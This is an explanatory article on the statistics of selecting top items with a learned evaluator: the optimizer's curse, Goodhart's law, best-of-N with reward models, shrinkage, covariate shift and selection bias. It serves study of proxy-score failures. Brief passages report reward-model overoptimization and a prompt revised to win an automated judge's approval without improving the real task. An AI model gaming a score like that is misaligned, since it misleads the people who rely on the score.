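# Ranking a large dataset with an evaluator trained on a small, biased sample: errors at the top of the ranking

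## What does it mean to rank a large dataset with an evaluator trained on a small sample?

People can't judge every item in a very large collection, such as the pages of a web crawl, the molecules a laboratory could make, or the answers a language model could write to one question. A common workaround is to have people judge a small sample, train a model to predict their judgements, and use this model, called a learned evaluator, to score the rest. The owner of the collection then sorts the items by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

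The method takes little effort and often works, but the items at the very top of the list tend to be worse than their scores suggest, and are sometimes worse than a random pick. This can happen even with an evaluator that looks accurate on average.

Fields with little else in common use this method. Chatbot developers have a language model write several answers to a question and return the one that scores highest under a reward model, a learned evaluator usually trained on human preferences. Teams that collect training text for language models score the documents in a web crawl by their resemblance to a small trusted collection and keep the top share. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM among the models built this way. Chemists predict a property, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, for every molecule in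 a library far too big to test, and run laboratory tests only on the few with the best predictions.

### The procedure

Suppose a textbook publisher owns one million short explanations of scientific topics and wants the best hundred. An explanation's true value to the publisher is how much a student learns from it, and measuring that for even one explanation takes a classroom trial. So the publisher does the following.

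1. Pick 2,000 explanations and have teachers try them out and grade them. These form the labelled sample.
2. Fit a model that predicts the grade from the text.
3. Run the model over all one million explanations, which are the pool. The number that comes out for each explanation is its proxy score.
4. Sort the pool by proxy score. An item's place in the order, as a fraction, is its score quantile: 0.5 in the middle, 0.9999 for an item with a hundred others above it, 1 at the very top.
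5. Keep the top hundred.

Only the order of the scores matters in the last step. A model that scored every explanation ten points too high would still pick the right hundred. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses a constant error like this to show that a badly calibrated score can be harmless for selection. Errors do damage when they differ from item to item and so change the items' order.

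True value is an idealisation. The teachers' grades are themselves a stand-in for learning, and human preferences between two chatbot answers can likewise miss what people really want. Researchers who study selection errors need the true value of many items, so some define it by construction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of those labels to train smaller reward models. They could then get the "true" value of any answer from the large model without asking a person. They acknowledge that this set-up leaves out any gap between what the judges choose and what people intend.

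### How a sample becomes biased

A random draw of 2,000 explanations would resemble the million fairly well, but real labelled samples are seldom drawn at random. The publisher may know mostly physics teachers, who grade mostly physics. Teachers may skip the long derivations because they take an hour each, so the sample contains only material that is quick to judge. An editor may have sent out only explanations that already looked promising, so the model is not trained on the plausible-looking failures it will later have to reject. Or the grades may be five years old, from before half the pool existed. In each case the sample is biased because some kinds of item are over-represented in it or missing from it, compared with the pool.

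Convenience also influences the choice of examples in well-known systems. According to Nait Saada and colleagues, the filter for LLaMA's web text used Wikipedia as its example of good writing. Wikipedia is clean, large and free, but encyclopedia articles are only one of the many genres on the web.

In what statisticians call covariate shift, only the mix of items differs between sample and pool, while the relation between an item and its true value stays the same. Even in this mild case, the evaluator must extrapolate to items unlike any in its sample, which are called out of distribution. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may infer that longer is always better, even though extra words add nothing beyond some length. The sample contains no answers long enough to contradict this inference. *Categorizing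 Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes the more general point that the exact shape of a relationship is hard to find from a limited range of observations, even if the relationship is the same everywhere. For example, a gentle curve looks like a straight line over a short stretch.

### Why average accuracy says little about the top

The usual way to check an evaluator is to hold back some labelled items, score them, and average the errors. This average barely reflects errors at the top of a large ranking. In the publisher's pool, the hundred top-ranked items are 0.01% of the total. Suppose the evaluator's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are off by 0.9 on each of those hundred because it scored very bad explanations highly, and off by 0.05 on average elsewhere. The average error over the whole pool is then about 0.0501. The share of correctly ordered pairs also changes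 little, falling by only 0.02 percentage points if the evaluator gets every comparison involving those hundred items wrong. A test set of 1,000 items drawn at random from the pool also has about a 90% chance of containing none of the hundred.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an artificial test to isolate the problem. The proxy score equals the true value except at the upper end of the range, where better answers get lower scores. A method that always takes the highest score therefore selects from the one region where the evaluator is wrong.

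Errors need not cluster at the top of the scale to spoil a shortlist. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for the simplest evaluator, one that only passes or rejects. Let p be the share of good items in the pool, α the share of bad items that pass, and β the share of good items that the evaluator rejects. Then the share of good items among those that pass is

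p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

Suppose 1% of the items in a pool are good, and an evaluator passes 5% of the bad items and rejects 10% of the good ones. It is right about 95% of all items, but only about 15% of the items it passes are good. The rest are false positives, items with a high proxy score and a low true value. Bad items are so common that passing 5% of them produces more than five false positives for every good item that passes. Drawing more candidates does not fix this, because the chance that the chosen item is good never rises above about 15%.

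This arithmetic shows only what can happen. In practice, an evaluator that is poor at the top is often mediocre elsewhere too. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 combinations of task and reward model and found that ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where limiting the number of candidates would help about as well as a statistic computed from the top of the ranking alone. Low average accuracy is therefore a useful warning, but high average accuracy is weaker reassurance. In one of the paper's simulations, the evaluator kept a rank accuracy of 0.83 even though drawing more candidates eventually made the choice worse.

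### Best-of-N as a pool of size N

With language models, the pool is usually generated on demand. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-N, and it is the same as taking the top item from a pool of N.

N determines how high the winner tends to rank among all the answers the model could have written. If u is the winner's score quantile among those answers, u has probability density N·u^(N−1) and mean N/(N + 1). The mean is 0.8 for best-of-4, 0.985 for best-of-64 and 0.9999 for best-of-10,000. At N = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1%.

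This puts shortlists and best-of-N on one scale. Splitting the publisher's million explanations into a hundred random groups of 10,000 and taking the best of each gives a list almost as selective as the top hundred overall. Findings about best-of-10,000 therefore apply quite directly to the publisher's problem, while findings about best-of-16 apply much less directly. Suppose again that the evaluator is sound except in the top 0.01% of the population. With this same evaluator, a best-of-16 winner falls in that region about once in 600 tries, and a best-of-10,000 winner falls there 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues conclude that nobody should extrapolate a rising quality curve beyond the largest pool tested.

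### Choosing from a fixed pool and training against the score

Training against an evaluator's score changes the items being scored, whereas sorting a pool leaves them unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's score is the reward. After each round, the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the next round starts from the adjusted model. The model comes to produce answers that were practically absent from its original output. Revising a prompt can have a similar effect without changing the model. Wahi describes a production case in which a revised prompt adopted words that an automated judge scored highly. The pass rate for the system's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at its actual task, finding defects, did not change.

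Gao and colleagues compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning by running both against the same reward models. They measured how far each method had moved from the original language model using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (in nats), a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-N, if no scores tie, the divergence equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, which grows very slowly: 3.2 nats at N = 64, 5.9 at N = 1,000, and about 10 at N = 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, it can grow much faster. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-N, OpenAI reports typically reaching around 10 nats by reinforcement learning, in tasks such as summarisation, before true quality started to fall.

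However, this distance is not a fair way to compare the methods, because reinforcement learning requires much more of it for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues compared true value with proxy score instead, the two methods looked far more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy score and true value and peaked at a higher true value.

Some conclusions therefore carry over between selection and training, though more reliably from selection to training. Training can exploit an error that misleads selection from a pool, so a bad result from best-of-N is a warning about training against the same evaluator. A bad result from training is weaker evidence about a fixed pool, since selection can return only what the pool contains. But a larger pool is more likely to contain rare errors. Suppose one answer in 100,000 uses a trick that earns an undeservedly high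 score. Sixty-four draws will almost never include such an answer, whereas training can make the trick common. A pool of a million will contain about ten examples, and sorting will put all ten at the top.

Whether a pool is fixed also depends on whether the people who write its items respond to the model. If writers learn which explanations the publisher's model ranks highly, they will write next year's explanations to suit. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse this situation, in which a model is trained on clean data and later applicants alter their characteristics, at some cost, in response to it. They find that standard cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back parts of its own training data, fails to detect the resulting bias because the held-back items are as clean as the rest.

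### Goodhart's law

The general name for these failures is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A score that tracks quality well may track it less well once people use it to choose. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which raising the score further becomes useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

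Manheim and Garrabrant sort the causes into four kinds. In the regressional kind, choosing high-scoring items also favours items whose errors happen to raise their scores. In the extremal kind, the highest scores belong to unusual items for which the old relation between score and value no longer holds. The causal kind requires someone to intervene in the system, and the adversarial kind requires other agents with their own goals. Only the regressional and extremal kinds can affect a pool that stays fixed, because they require only selection.

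A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects to counting the regressional kind as Goodhart's law, because the original law does not seem to be about ordinary noise and a definition that included it would be very broad. The objection is about terminology, but it points to a real difference between noise and bias. Ordinary noise makes top items overrated even when the labelled sample is perfectly fair, though an overrated item may still be the best one available. A biased sample can cause a worse error by putting the wrong items on top. Mathematics can partly answer how much of the trouble comes from each, and at what pool size disappointment turns into actual harm. It takes measurement to find out how often this happens with real reward models, text filters and molecule searches, and whether anyone can detect or prevent it without labelling the whole pool.

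## Why are the top-ranked items overrated even when the training sample is fair?

Suppose the publisher draws its 2,000 explanations at random from the million, so that no kind of explanation is over-represented. The evaluator still makes errors, because 2,000 grades are too few for it to learn everything that makes an explanation useful. Some scores come out too high and others too low, and these errors roughly cancel across the whole pool. They don't cancel among the top hundred, because an explanation is more likely to get there if its score is too high.

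### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would equal the option's true value on average over many repeated studies, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

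*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example in which three options are all worth exactly 0. Each estimate is off by a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate is therefore the one with the largest error, and its estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. This expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

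Equal options are the worst case. Smith and Winkler also spread the three options out, with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. A simulation error spoiled their original figures for this case, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them:

| Gap between options (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
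| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment shrinks slowly as the gaps between the options grow. When the options differ by one standard deviation of the error, disappointment is still nearly two-thirds of its maximum.

Disappointment can't be negative on average, even if the errors aren't normal. The proof starts by comparing the winner, which has the highest score, with the item that is truly best.

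1. The winner's score minus its own true value is at least as large as the winner's score minus the best item's true value, because no item is worth more than the best one.
2. That second difference is at least as large as the best item's score minus the best item's true value, because no item scores higher than the winner.
3. The best item's score minus its true value is zero on average, because the scores are unbiased.

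On average, the winner's score is therefore at least as high as its true value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the two are equal on average only if there is no chance of picking the wrong item.

The top-ranked items are less overrated when items share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, the winner's estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. A learned evaluator's errors are partly shared, since similar items tend to get similar scores. A pool with many near-copies therefore has fewer independent chances of an overestimate than its size suggests.

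The winner's curse is an older, closely related idea that comes from auctions. If several builders bid for a contract and each estimates the cost honestly, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated it and may lose money on the job. People who run online experiments now use the same term when they test many versions of a product, launch the one with the best result, and see a smaller gain than they measured in the test.

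The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that a naive estimate of a decision's outcome is too optimistic even when the decision isn't a bad one. In 2007, he studied a version of the problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. When someone makes many separate choices between two options and adds up the estimates for the chosen ones, the total is too high.

Best-of-N selection over many prompts causes the same overrating. Suppose a developer draws two equally good answers to each of 100,000 prompts, keeps the higher-scoring one each time, and averages the scores of the answers kept. If the scoring errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the average will be about 0.56 too high. Adding more prompts won't reduce this bias, because the error in the higher score is positive on average for every prompt.

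### A worked example with 10,000 items

In most pools the items differ in value, so a high score partly reflects a high true value. That part is larger when the true values vary widely compared with the evaluator's errors.

Suppose the true values of the items in a pool are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each proxy score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the scores is then 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and true value accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of it. Because both distributions are normal, an item's expected true value is also 80% of its score. An item that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1.6.

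Gao and colleagues give the general formula for reward models. If errors average zero, it is

expected true value = m + (s − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where s is the item's score, m is the average true value in the pool, τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is the standard deviation of the errors.

If F(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the chance that all n independent draws do is F(x)ⁿ, which gives the distribution of their maximum. For 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum averages about 3.85, so this is the expected value of the truly best item. The scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of √1.25 ≈ 1.118, so the top score averages about 3.85 × 1.118 ≈ 4.30. The item with that score has an expected true value of 4.30/1.25 ≈ 3.44.

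So the winner is overrated by about 0.86. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes this gap from the gap between the winner's score and the value of the best item in the pool, here about 0.45, and from regret, the value lost by picking the winner instead of the best item, here about 0.41. For someone who only wants good items, regret is the quantity that matters, and it depends on which item they pick, not on its score.

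The winner is still a very good item. Its true value will usually lie between about 2.6 and 4.3, while a random pick averages 0. Larger errors change this picture as follows, again for a pool of 10,000:

| Standard deviation of errors | Average top score | Expected true value of that item | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.30 | 3.44 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 5.44 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 8.61 | 1.72 | 6.89 |

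A noisier evaluator produces a higher top score but a worse top item. A publisher who compared two evaluators by the average score of their shortlists could therefore choose the worse evaluator. Even in the last row, the top item is on average far better than a random pick, and it has only about a 3% chance of being worse than the average item.

### Why the order can survive when the levels don't

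In the example, every item's expected true value is its score divided by 1.25. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so the hundred items with the highest scores also have the highest expected true values. Nobody who has only the scores can pick a better hundred on average. The publisher should keep the same shortlist but expect the items' true values to be lower, on average, than their scores.

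Inflated scores still matter when someone uses them for more than ranking. The publisher may plan to buy every explanation that scores above 4, or to commission new ones only if the old ones score below 3. Both rules compare scores with a fixed standard, so inflation will make the pool look better than it is. A laboratory has the same problem when it decides whether the top of its list justifies the cost of a test.

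Correcting the scores for this overrating leaves the order unchanged only if the errors have the same spread for every item and the items come from one common population. If the publisher knows that teachers write better explanations on average than students, it should consider who wrote each explanation as well as its score. A teacher's explanation may then be a better choice than a student's with a slightly higher score.

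### When some scores are noisier than others

Suppose two items come from the population in the example, but the evaluator scores them with different precision. The first scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, so its expected true value is 3/1.25 = 2.4. The second scores 3.5 with an error standard deviation of 2. Its score variance is 1 + 4 = 5, so its expected true value is 3.5/5 = 0.7. The second item ranks higher but is probably much worse. It would need a score of 12 to match the first item's expected true value.

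Such differences arise even in a perfectly fair sample. If one explanation in a thousand is about glaciology, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about two of them. Physics may have several hundred. The evaluator's scores for glaciology will be much less reliable, although the sample represents both subjects in exactly the right proportion. (A subject that is missing from the sample altogether can cause errors that don't average out.)

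A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of how many coins it contains. One box contains 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine contain 45 each, and the commenter made each of their labels by adding to 45 the difference between two random numbers of up to 20. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box with 50 coins is the best, but it ranks sixth by its label, and anyone who trusts the labels will take the box marked 60.

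Each label in this example is unbiased. The noisy boxes cluster at the top of the ranking because there are nine of them and their errors are large. They also cluster at the bottom, with labels of 36 and 37, but people looking for the best box don't check there.

### Shrinking scores toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank items by their expected true values instead of their raw scores. This requires a prior, which is the distribution of true values expected before seeing any scores, and a statement of how large the errors are. Bayes' rule combines these with each item's score to give its expected true value. With normal distributions, this is the formula above with each item's own error variance in place of σ². The adjustment, called shrinkage, pulls every score toward the average, and pulls noisier scores more strongly.

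If the prior and the error sizes are right, shrinkage removes all of the average disappointment. An item's corrected score is then the average true value of items with the same evidence, so the top item's true value matches its corrected score on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the choices also improve, or at least get no worse. The corrected ranking puts the item with the highest expected true value first, and no other rule based on the same scores can choose better on average.

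*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) checks the claim by simulating 10,000 experiments and keeping only those whose measured effect passes a standard significance test. Whatever the significance threshold, the raw estimates of the effects in this group are too high on average, while the shrunken estimates are correct on average.

*SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving language model prompts, applies shrinkage to real tests of competing prompts. The noise in its data was larger than the true differences between prompts, so the correction was substantial.

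Another commenter on the coin-box post objects that the corrected numbers are just new estimates with the same problem. But the original and corrected estimates are unbiased in different senses. The original estimates are right on average for a given true value, so repeated studies of an item worth 2 will average 2. Corrected estimates are right on average for a given score, so all the items with a corrected score of 2 have an average true value of 2. Someone choosing from a list needs the second property because they know the scores and not the true values. However, corrected estimates have it only if the prior and the error sizes are right, so the objection has some force. Ben-Haim raises the same difficulty when he asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

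Suppose the publisher believes that true values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1. The publisher will shrink the top score of 4.30 only to about 4.05, though the item will be worth about 3.44. Believing that the errors are half their real size leads to the same mistake. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, people's priors are generally too wide, because a wide prior expresses ignorance, and so the correction removes only part of the optimism. A wrong prior distorts the corrected scores, but it can put items in the wrong order only if the typical size of the error differs between them. Under a prior with a standard deviation of 10, the two items from the earlier example get corrected scores of 2.99 and 3.37, which puts the wrong one on top again.

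In an earlier version of the simulation paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. They propose adjusting the amount of shrinkage separately for each experiment to make the method more robust. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which uses the estimates to help determine the average they shrink toward.

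A large pool shows how widely the scores vary, but that variation combines true differences with errors. To separate them, the publisher has to know how large the errors tend to be. In an online experiment, this can be calculated from the number of users and how much their behaviour varies. A learned evaluator usually gives a single score with no margin of error, and running it again gives the same score. The publisher therefore has to estimate the errors by comparing the evaluator's scores with teachers' grades on explanations it was not trained on. A random sample of these will include almost none from the top of the pool.

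Training a learned evaluator already does some of the shrinking. A model that minimised squared error on unlimited fair data would score each item at the average true value of items with the same features, so its high scores would be right on average. A model fitted to 2,000 examples scores some items above that average and others below it, depending on which examples were in the sample. Selecting the top-ranked items favours those scored too high. Regularisation, a family of training methods that penalise extreme fits, reduces these errors but doesn't guarantee the right amount of shrinkage at the top.

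With a second, independent measurement, the publisher doesn't need a prior. It can choose a hundred explanations by score, have teachers grade them, and use the average new grade to estimate their quality. The new grades didn't affect which explanations it chose, so selection can't have inflated them. A second model trained on the same 2,000 examples wouldn't work, because it would share many of the first model's errors.

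### Regressional Goodhart

The optimizer's curse is a case of regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant model regressional Goodhart as the worked example does, with a metric that equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. They call it the most fundamental of the Goodhart effects and say that it "cannot be avoided".

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, seems to disagree, calling regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" Both descriptions are right, but about different quantities. In the pool of 10,000, Bayes' rule corrects the winner's expected value from 4.30 to 3.44, which removes the overestimate. It doesn't recover the 0.41 lost by missing the best item, because the scores don't contain the information needed to find it. Only better measurement can reduce that loss. The forum post *Some Comments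 on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* describes regressional errors as irreducible in the same sense.

The normal model also predicts that if equal, independent, normal errors are the only problem, the chosen item's true value will keep rising with its score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues derive this for reward models and find nearly the same result for non-normal errors that stay within narrow limits. But in their experiments, true value first rose with the proxy score and then fell. They conclude that either the errors broke the model's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect contributed.

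The assumptions break if the errors have long tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the tail of the errors determines whether further selection is useless or harmful. The assumptions also break under extremal Goodhart, in which the relation between score and value changes at the top. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation (estimating between known points) and extrapolation (estimating beyond them). Shrinkage works for interpolation, where the size of past errors is a fair guide to the next one, but it may fail for items unlike any in the labelled sample.

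## What changes when the training sample is biased?

The errors of an evaluator trained on a fair sample roughly cancel across the pool. The optimizer's curse arises because selecting the highest scores favours items whose errors are positive. A biased sample can make the scores for a whole class of items consistently too high or too low. Grading more items of the kinds already in the sample won't correct this.

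Three separate faults in the training sample can cause ranking errors. Under covariate shift, the mix of items in the sample differs from the mix in the pool. Under selection on the outcome, an item's true value affects whether anyone grades it. And some features may never vary in the sample, or may always vary together, so the evaluator can't learn the effect of each one from the grades.

### Covariate shift: a worked example

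Suppose the publisher's explanations differ only in length, x, which is spread evenly from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. Short explanations leave too much out and long ones are hard to follow, so an explanation's true value is 4x(1 − x). This is 0 at both ends and peaks at 1 when x = 0.5.

The teachers don't have time to grade long texts, so the sample includes only texts with lengths from 0 to 0.4. Suppose the teachers grade perfectly and the sample is arbitrarily large, so that noise doesn't affect the example.

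The publisher fits a straight line by least squares. On the range from 0 to a, the line closest to x² is ax − a²/6, so the line closest to 4x − 4x² is 4(1 − a)x + 2a²/3. With a = 0.4, this is 2.4x + 0.107. The line explains 97% of the variance in the grades and puts every pair of graded explanations in the right order, because true value rises with length up to 0.4. A test on held-back grades would give the same results.

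| Length (x) | Within the sample's range? | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | Yes | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | No | 1.31 | 1 |
| 0.75 | No | 1.91 | 0.75 |
| 1 | No | 2.51 | 0 |

The rank correlation between score and true value is 0 over the whole pool, because the score keeps rising with length after true value starts to fall. The top 1% of the ranking has an average true value of 0.02, compared with 0.67 for the whole pool. The best explanation, at x = 0.5, ranks exactly in the middle, behind half a million others.

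The calibration curve, which gives the average true value at each score quantile, rises until the middle of the ranking and then falls to zero. Shrinking the scores wouldn't help, because their order would stay the same. More grades from the same range wouldn't help either, because even two million would give the same line.

### How errors grow with distance from the sample

Real grades are noisy, and noise does more damage far from the sample even when a straight line is the right model. The standard regression formula for the variance of a prediction at x₀ is

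σ² · [1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²],

where n is the number of grades, σ is the standard deviation of their noise, and x̄ is the average x in the sample. The first term comes from uncertainty about the line's height. The second comes from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further the line extends.

For a sample spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, the bracket equals 1/n at the centre, 4/n at the edge and 49/n at x = 1. The typical error for the longest explanation is therefore seven times the error at the centre. Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3* that when the linear model is right, this extra error still shrinks in proportion to 1/n on a shifted population. Enough grades would then fix the problem, but the publisher would need 49 times as many to predict the longest explanations as precisely as those at the centre.

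With several features, the formula becomes σ² · x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀, where X is the table of the sample's features and x₀ is the list of the new item's features. The variance is largest for items that differ from the sample in directions where the sample varies little.

In the one-feature case, an error in the slope moves all the long explanations up or down together. With many features, items can be unfamiliar in many ways, so the errors push some of them to the top and others to the bottom. Suppose 10,000 items in a pool of a million are unfamiliar. True values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar items and 3.5 for unfamiliar ones. If the true values and errors are independent and normal, about 1,360 of the unfamiliar items score above 4, compared with about 170 of the 990,000 familiar ones.

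Nearly nine in ten of the items that score above 4 come from the unfamiliar 1% of the pool, and the same is true below −4. An unfamiliar item that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 0.3, compared with 3.2 for a familiar item with the same score.

Even a fair sample may include few or no items on rare subjects such as glaciology, so the evaluator can misjudge those items and rank some of them too high. A biased sample makes this problem worse because it can also underrepresent common kinds of item.

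### Models that fall back to the average

A straight line continues its trend beyond the sample, but some models predict an average value for items unlike any they were trained on. Gaussian process regression, which predicts an item's value from its similarity to graded items, usually works this way. Suppose the publisher uses a model that is accurate up to x = 0.4 and gives every longer explanation the average grade in the sample, 0.59. The explanations in the top 1% of its ranking then have lengths between 0.39 and 0.40 and an average true value of about 0.96. This is a very good shortlist, but it leaves out all the explanations with lengths between 0.4 and 0.6, which are better.

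The loss is small here because the sample almost reaches the best length. If the sample had stopped at 0.2, the top 1% would have averaged about 0.63, slightly worse than a random pick. Falling back to the average therefore prevents absurd scores but doesn't guarantee a good choice.

A decision tree instead repeats the value it learned at the edge of the sample, so all explanations longer than 0.4 would tie for first place. A random pick among them would average 0.72. Neural networks may extrapolate or fall back, depending on their design and training.

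The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily the publisher can discover them. An extrapolating model fills the shortlist with false positives, which teachers discover as soon as they try the items. A model that falls back to the average leaves good unfamiliar items off the shortlist, so nobody tests them or finds out that they were good.

### Importance weighting

If the sample contains too few items of some kind, one remedy is to give each of them more weight in training. This is importance weighting, which Shimodaira proposed for covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Each graded item gets the weight

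w(x) = (density of such items in the pool) / (density of such items in the sample).

Suppose physics makes up 90% of the sample and biology 10%, while the pool is half physics and half biology. Each physics grade gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each biology grade gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted average error in the sample then estimates the average error in the pool. Shimodaira showed that when the model is too simple to express the true relation, this ratio of pool share to sample share is the best weight in large samples.

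When the model can express the true relation, ordinary training works without weights, given enough data. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, report that some critics therefore consider weighting unnecessary and would use a more complex model instead. They reply that overly complex models have huge variance. In the length example, a quadratic curve could match the true values exactly. But if the publisher had only 50 grades, each with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the quadratic's prediction at x = 1 would typically be off by about 0.75, on a scale where the best explanation is worth 1. With 2,000 grades, the typical error would fall to 0.12.

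Weighting increases variance. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted grades that would give about the same precision. In the physics and biology example, 2,000 grades have an effective size of 720.

Importance weighting can't correct the fit where the sample has no items. In the length example, the sample is 2.5 times as dense as the pool everywhere between 0 and 0.4, so every grade gets the same weight of 0.4, and the publisher gets the same line as before. Above 0.4, the formula would divide by zero, and there are no grades to weight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) requires the sample's density to be at least some positive number ε wherever the pool has items. If no such number exists, weighting is "inapplicable without modification".

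A few unfamiliar items in the sample may satisfy this condition without helping much. Suppose two of the publisher's 2,000 grades are for explanations longer than 0.4. Each gets a weight of 600, so together they make up 60% of the total weight. The effective sample size is then less than 6, and the fitted line depends mostly on those two explanations.

*Mandoline* (2021) tests a similar case with 10,000 artificial items in the sample and 10,000 in the pool. One relevant feature had the value 0 in 25% of the sample items and 75% of the pool items. The researchers then added an irrelevant feature to every pool item but only a small fraction of the sample items. They estimated the weights with a classifier trained to tell sample items from pool items, which gave very high weights to the few sample items with the irrelevant feature. When few enough sample items had that feature, the weighted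 estimate of the pool's average value was worse than the unweighted one.

In practice, the densities are unknown, so their ratio has to be estimated. Sugiyama and colleagues estimate it directly, because estimating two densities separately tends to work poorly when items have many features. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes either that the ratio stays below some limit or that its exact value is known. A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the variance but leaves some of the bias. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes two usual ways of choosing the power and criticizes both for selecting a single value and ignoring the uncertainty about it.

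Even perfect weights can't make a model fit a relationship it can't represent. If the sample covered every length and the publisher weighted it perfectly, the best straight line for the pool would be flat, giving every explanation a score of 0.67. The model would no longer put the worst explanations on top, but it couldn't rank them at all.

### Selection on the outcome

Importance weighting assumes that graded and ungraded items with the same features have the same average value. The assumption fails if someone chose which items to grade by looking at their quality. The economist James Heckman published a well-known treatment of this problem in 1979. A standard example is wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs. People who could earn little may choose not to work, so workers' wages overstate what others with the same education could earn.

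Suppose the publisher sends the teachers every physics explanation in a batch, but only the biology explanations that an editor judges to be good. Among explanations with the same measured features, true values in both subjects are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the editor judges perfectly and passes only biology explanations with true values above 0, the graded biology explanations will average 0.80. A model trained on these grades will score biology explanations 0.80 too high, so it will rank an average one above a physics explanation with an expected value of 0.5.

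The general formula, set out in the teaching notes *The Heckman Sample Selection Model*, has a separate equation for whether an item enters the sample. For items with given features, the average value in the sample is

true average + ρσ · φ(z)/Φ(z).

Here, z measures how strongly the features favour selection, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. σ is the standard deviation of the part of true value that the features don't explain, and ρ is the correlation between that part and the part of selection they don't explain. If ρ is 0, selection doesn't bias ordinary regression.

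The ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) grows as the editor selects a smaller fraction of items. Suppose the editor distrusts forum posts and passes only the best 2.3% of them. Then z is −2, and the graded posts are worth 2.37 more on average than forum posts as a whole. A model trained on them will score forum posts as excellent, though the pool also contains the 97.7% that the editor would have rejected. The model will therefore most overrate the kinds of item the editor trusts least.

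Heckman's correction estimates each item's chance of selection, Φ(z), from the features of both graded and ungraded items. It then adds φ(z)/Φ(z) to the regression as an extra variable, which separates the effect of selection from the effects of the features. The method assumes normally distributed errors, and it works much better if the publisher knows something that influenced selection but not quality, such as which editor was on duty.

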